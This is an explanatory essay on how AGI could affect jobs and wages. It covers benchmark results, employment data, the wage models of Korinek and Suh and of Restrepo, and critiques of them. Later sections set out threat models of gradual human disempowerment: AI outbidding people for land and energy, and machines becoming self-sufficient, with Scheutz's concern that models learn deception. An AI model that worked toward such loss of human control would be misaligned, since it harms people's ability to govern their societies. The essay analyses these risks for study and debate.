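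A month after GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, with a very different result. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, such as product animations, architectural plans and small video games. Half had taken more than about 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on six projects, or 2.5 percent.

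The tests differ partly in the kind of work they involve. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, slides and spreadsheets, which suit a language model, while many of the freelance projects require a system to look at a video or a three-dimensional model and notice what is wrong with it. The freelance projects are also larger, and one unusable file can make the whole delivery unacceptable, so an agent can do most of the parts well and still fail nearly every project, as with other long tasks.

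According to *Keep the Future Human*, AGI would allow digital systems to replace people wholesale because it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. GDPval requires competent work in many occupations but little autonomy, because each task comes with its instructions and files. It also leaves out most physical work, so its nursing tasks are only those that produce a document.

Models have improved a lot since these 2025 scores. But when Epoch AI tried much newer models on its own staff's work, none met the standard for an employee. Models can do a large and growing share of office tasks but cannot yet do all the work of most office jobs.

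### What has happened to jobs

The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen track employment by occupation and age group, using records from ADP, which runs the payroll for millions of American workers. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do. In August 2025, they reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to the less exposed ones. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they put employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers.

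A gap of 19 percent measures the change in the exposed group's employment relative to the comparison group's, so it does not mean that AI destroyed 19 percent of these jobs. The gap would be 19 percent if employment fell by 11 percent in the exposed group and grew by 10 percent in the comparison group, or if it stayed the same in the exposed group and grew by 23 percent in the comparison group.

Remote work is a rival explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, so people can do them from home. Beginners learn a lot from colleagues who sit nearby. The economists Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers, especially junior ones, got less feedback on their code when their teammates worked elsewhere. A company whose experienced staff work from home therefore has less reason to hire beginners, whether or not it uses AI.

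Remote work probably does not explain the whole gap. In 2025 the Stanford team found a similar decline when they left out occupations suited to remote work. Remote work also spread in 2020, more than two years before the gap opened. The early part of the decline is also hard to blame on AI, because the models of 2023 could do little of a junior programmer's job unaided. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies had hired more people during the pandemic than they wanted to keep. AI is a more plausible cause of the recent widening than of the first drop.

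When AI greatly increases output at one stage of a job, the stages that people still do may limit the final result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find out whether it works for customers, and as long as they do, faster coding makes their time more valuable. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, which suggests another limit, since faster coding doesn't give users more time for new software.

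### Comparative advantage and the limit on pay

People could keep their jobs even if machines became better at everything, for a reason the economist David Ricardo gave in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Suppose a company has 100 machine-hours and needs 800 designs and some inspections. In an hour, a machine can do 10 designs or 20 inspections, and a person can do 1 design or 10 inspections. The designs take 80 machine-hours, and the machines can do 400 inspections in the other 20. If the company also employs people for 100 hours to inspect, they add 1,000 inspections, for a total of 1,400.

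The machines are better inspectors than people, but a machine could produce five designs in the time it takes to do ten inspections, while a person could produce only one in the time they take to do ten. People therefore have a comparative advantage in inspecting. As long as machine time is scarce, the company gains by leaving some work to people.

Even if people still have work, it may not pay enough to live on. If an hour of inspection by a person saves a company half a machine-hour, and a machine-hour costs $60, the company will pay up to $30 for the person's hour. If the price of a machine-hour falls to $1, the company will pay at most 50 cents, because 50 cents' worth of computation does the same work. The person's wage falls even though they are as productive as before. In many countries a wage of 50 cents an hour would be illegal, so the company would leave all the inspection to machines.

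The harm from a low wage depends on what the wage can buy. If machines also make clothes and medicines nearly free, 50 cents could buy more than it does today. Housing and food are less likely to become cheap, because they need land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable even while the economy grows fast.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

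In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh work out when automation raises wages and when it makes them collapse. They divide human work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and rank the tasks by how much computation a machine needs for them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises steadily as computing power grows. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

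At first, automation raises wages, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later it lowers them, because displaced workers compete for fewer and fewer tasks. Investment in more machines pushes wages up again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, in which wages can fall even if some tasks are never automated.

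| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | Grow at about 2 percent a year, roughly like output |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks very soon, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

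The 5 and 20 years come from an estimate that Hinton gave in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 appeared. The model therefore shows what could happen to wages if Hinton was right, rather than predicting when AGI will arrive.

In this model wages stay above zero after a collapse. With the starting values that Korinek and Suh chose, the wage falls by 64 percent, from about 1.40 units of output to 0.50. In the baseline AGI scenario it then stays at 0.50 while output grows by 18 percent a year. The wage can fall this far before machines can do every task. If the stock of machines stayed at its starting level, it would happen once they could do 82 percent of tasks. There would then be more workers than the other 18 percent required, and the surplus workers would have to compete with machines.

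If human work has no upper limit of complexity, the speed of automation can determine whether wages grow or collapse. With the same values, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over about 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 percent a year, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse. Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. When land or minerals earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years and reach the floor after 25, even under business as usual.

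The main dispute is therefore whether human work has an upper limit of complexity. Korinek and Suh reasonably argue that it does, because the brain can do only a finite amount of computation. But their model has a single typical household that supplies all the labour and owns all the machines. That household gets richer when wages collapse, because its income from machines rises by more than its wages fall. A family that owns no machines would lose most of its pay.

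### Restrepo's economy after AGI

Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of computation is enough to do any useful work, including physical work if the computers control machinery, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, in their *Discussion* (2025) of his paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, commend this way of defining AGI and write that putting it in economic terms makes a rigorous debate possible.

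He then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. An economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless that work becomes infinitely valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food and doing science. Growth doesn't require more supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. He proves that machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. He also proves that there may be some supplementary work that only people do.

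This can be true even though comparative advantage implies that machines and people should specialise. In the company above, people can do only 1,000 inspections in their 100 hours. If the company buys enough machines to make a thousand times as many designs and needs inspections to match, machines will have to inspect as well. The cost of machine inspection then limits what an inspector can earn. Supplementary work that machines never take over pays less than the computation needed to replace it would cost, because otherwise replacing it would be worthwhile.

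In the long run, output is proportional to the economy's computing power plus the computing power it would take to replace all human work. If replacing human work would take 100 units and the economy has 100 units, workers get at most half of all income. If the economy has 9,900 units, they get at most 1 percent. Wages need not be lower in the second case, because total income is 50 times as large. Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income approaches zero while wages stay positive.

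This could take a long time. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. Even on the lowest estimate, eight billion brains perform 80,000 times as many operations a second as those computers. But the comparison assumes that a machine needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, and for many tasks it needs far less, as when a pocket calculator does a bookkeeper's sums.

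Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because the economy before AGI in his proof has no computing power. He argues that some of the workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. But today's workers already use computers and other machines, and in a separate zone they would have to pay for them. With all machines removed from Korinek and Suh's formulas, the starting wage is 0.50, the same as after the collapse. AGI would therefore leave workers as a group no poorer than they would be without any machines, but it could leave them much poorer than they are now.

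Even his guarantee covers only total wages, so people with a particular skill can lose. It also fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone without AGI would have to compete for them. The losses would be most sudden where better algorithms, rather than more chips, allow machines to take over. In that case the machines already exist, so pay for a skill can drop as soon as a program masters the last task that depended on it.

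The two papers do differ on growth. Restrepo finds that AGI doing science makes growth faster but not explosive. If ideas get harder to find at a typical rate (a *β* of 1 in the earlier growth model) and computing power grows by 20 percent a year, output eventually grows by about 40 percent a year. But he takes the growth of computing power as given, so a richer economy cannot speed it up by buying more chips. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh let the economy invest its growing output in more machines, some of which do research. Output and wages then both explode, although Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to stop this eventually.

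### Work that people want from people

Perhaps people will always want some things done by other people. If everyone spent 10 percent of their income on human services, however rich they became, workers would receive at least 10 percent of all income, and their pay would rise with the economy. Restrepo's result rules this out only because he assumes that enough computation can replace any kind of work.

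He defends the assumption with the example of a therapist. An AI system could imitate the best therapists in the world, know the patient perfectly and be available at any hour. He doubts that many patients would insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from better medical treatment because it lacked the human touch. These examples are convincing because patients want to get well, and the therapist is a means to that. The argument is less convincing for a football match or a wedding speech, where the audience cares who is performing. A robot that ran faster than any athlete would not win the Olympic 100 metres, because people would not count it as a competitor.

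It is unclear how many people could earn a living from such work. Millions can watch the same match, so a few athletes earn most of the money. Live and personal services spread income more widely, but customers would have to keep preferring people to machines that were better and far cheaper.

Society can also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start to hold automation back after about 14 years. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost everything it could have produced. Korinek and Suh also doubt that every nostalgic job would last. If AI judges made demonstrably fairer decisions than human judges, it would be hard to justify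 making defendants face a human judge.

### What today's effects can show

Today's labour market provides little evidence about whether AGI would make wages collapse. Wages grow under business as usual, but they also grow slightly in the early years of the baseline AGI scenario. A Stanford study's finding of no widespread displacement is compatible with both scenarios, so it gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

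The gap between coding activity and releases has a similar weakness when used as a forecast. It exists partly because people still do the reviewing and deciding. A system that matched people at everything would also do those jobs, and that part of the gap would close. Other delays would remain however capable AI becomes, because customers need time to change their habits and factories need time to install machines. Current data are therefore more useful for estimating how quickly firms adopt AI than for predicting what happens once machines can do everything.

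Tracking what displaced workers earn in their next jobs would be more informative. If young programmers who can't find work move into jobs that pay as well, investment is still creating enough for people to do. If each wave of displaced workers ends up in worse-paid jobs, the crowding that Korinek and Suh describe may have started. Economists could also compare the cost of an hour of work in each occupation with the cost of the computation to replace it. Occupations where computation is already cheaper but people still have their jobs would show how much law, trust and habit protect workers.

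### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without an intelligence explosion, a robot uprising or even a disobedient AI system. The economy, culture and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. These institutions also cannot function without people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this less visible reason may matter more.

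In the United States, wages make up about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Companies make coffee for ordinary people because those people have money, which they have mainly because companies need their work. If AI does the work, that money goes to whoever owns the AI. People could still be comfortable if they own shares or receive benefits, but a shrinking part of the economy would produce what they want.

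Governments depend on people for taxes and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can decline to enforce a cruel rule. Automating the army and administration would remove those checks. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government automated in this way to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Rentier states tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they need less from them.

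Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its believers tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful it can become. If AI systems wrote, spread and consumed most of a culture's content, a harmful idea could thrive without healthy human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the three systems would correct each other. If people lost their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but they argue that this would make people dependent on the state just when it no longer depended on them. Companies would also have the money and a motive to influence elections and public opinion. They conclude that people's loss of influence could become irreversible and eventually lead to extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

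Making AI obedient would not solve this problem. Even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, pressure from competitors could lead owners to hand over one decision after another. The argument therefore differs from most warnings about superintelligence, and a slow arrival of AGI would not be enough to prevent this outcome.

### How strong the argument is

The comparison with oil states is some evidence that a government will neglect people it doesn't need, but it isn't proof. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its parties still have to win elections. Perhaps strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example is only a partial test of how a government would treat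 people it didn't need.

Who owns the machines matters too. Restrepo suggests either paying everyone an income from the gains or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. People would depend on the government's goodwill if it decided each year how much to pay them, but they would keep some economic power of their own if they owned shares in computing power that it couldn't easily take away. They would still depend on the state, though less, because courts and police would have to protect that property.

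Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people would notice the trend, form movements and fight over it, and that their resistance could slow or reverse it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also thinks the expectation of AGI could cause a major social upheaval before AGI exists, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

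This objection is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would gradually weaken resistance, but they don't estimate how strong either force is, and people have stopped many trends before. But Jedlička's argument makes the future less predictable, not necessarily safer, since a conflict could also end with one side using AI to suppress the other. Workers also have much more leverage before machines can replace them than afterwards, because a strike works by withholding labor the employer needs.

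Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the underlying picture of AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. The last step is usually slow. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electric power because they first had to be redesigned around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect many jobs to turn into directing and supervising AI, much as industrial workers moved from heavy manual work to running machines.

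The slow gains in software releases fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but they don't refute *Gradual Disempowerment*, which also describes a slow process. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will want people in control because poorly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues think companies that insist on human control will lose to those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right for as long as supervisors catch mistakes that the AI would miss. In chess, a person with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years, but today's programs gain little or nothing from human help. If AI supervision goes the same way, companies will have no commercial reason to pay supervisors, and only law or public pressure could make companies keep them.

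### Scheutz's answer

Scheutz argues that AI machines are not yet making humans obsolete, but that they could, and that people can still prevent it. He judges this mainly by whether machines are self-sufficient, meaning that they can develop, program and run themselves without people. They would also have to build and maintain their own hardware. By this standard, people would not be obsolete if machines still needed a few thousand technicians, even if most other people had no paid work because employers no longer needed them.

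He sees the development as a kind of evolution that doesn't require the machines to intend anything. Developers keep the models that score best on tests of intelligence and autonomy, and build the next ones from them. Each round therefore favours systems that can do more without help. The comparison is reasonable, but people do the selecting, and they could reward other qualities.

Scheutz proposes keeping generative AI out of robots, and using small, specialised models with separate programs that catch their errors. He would also train models only on scientific texts, so that they don't learn deception from stories about deceptive people. Keeping generative AI out of robots would delay self-sufficiency, because a system without a body can't repair a power station. The other proposals are mainly about safety and would do less for workers, because a small, well-checked model can replace an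 insurance claims clerk as easily as a large one can.

He expects companies and governments to resist these proposals, so he puts much of his hope in finding a safer design that is also cheaper. He notes that a general intelligence can run on very little power, since the human brain uses only about 20 watts. But cheaper machines would also lower the limit on wages. A machine that did a person's work on the same power as a brain would use about 0.3 cents of electricity an hour, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the machine itself were cheap to build, no employer would have an economic reason to pay a person much more than that.
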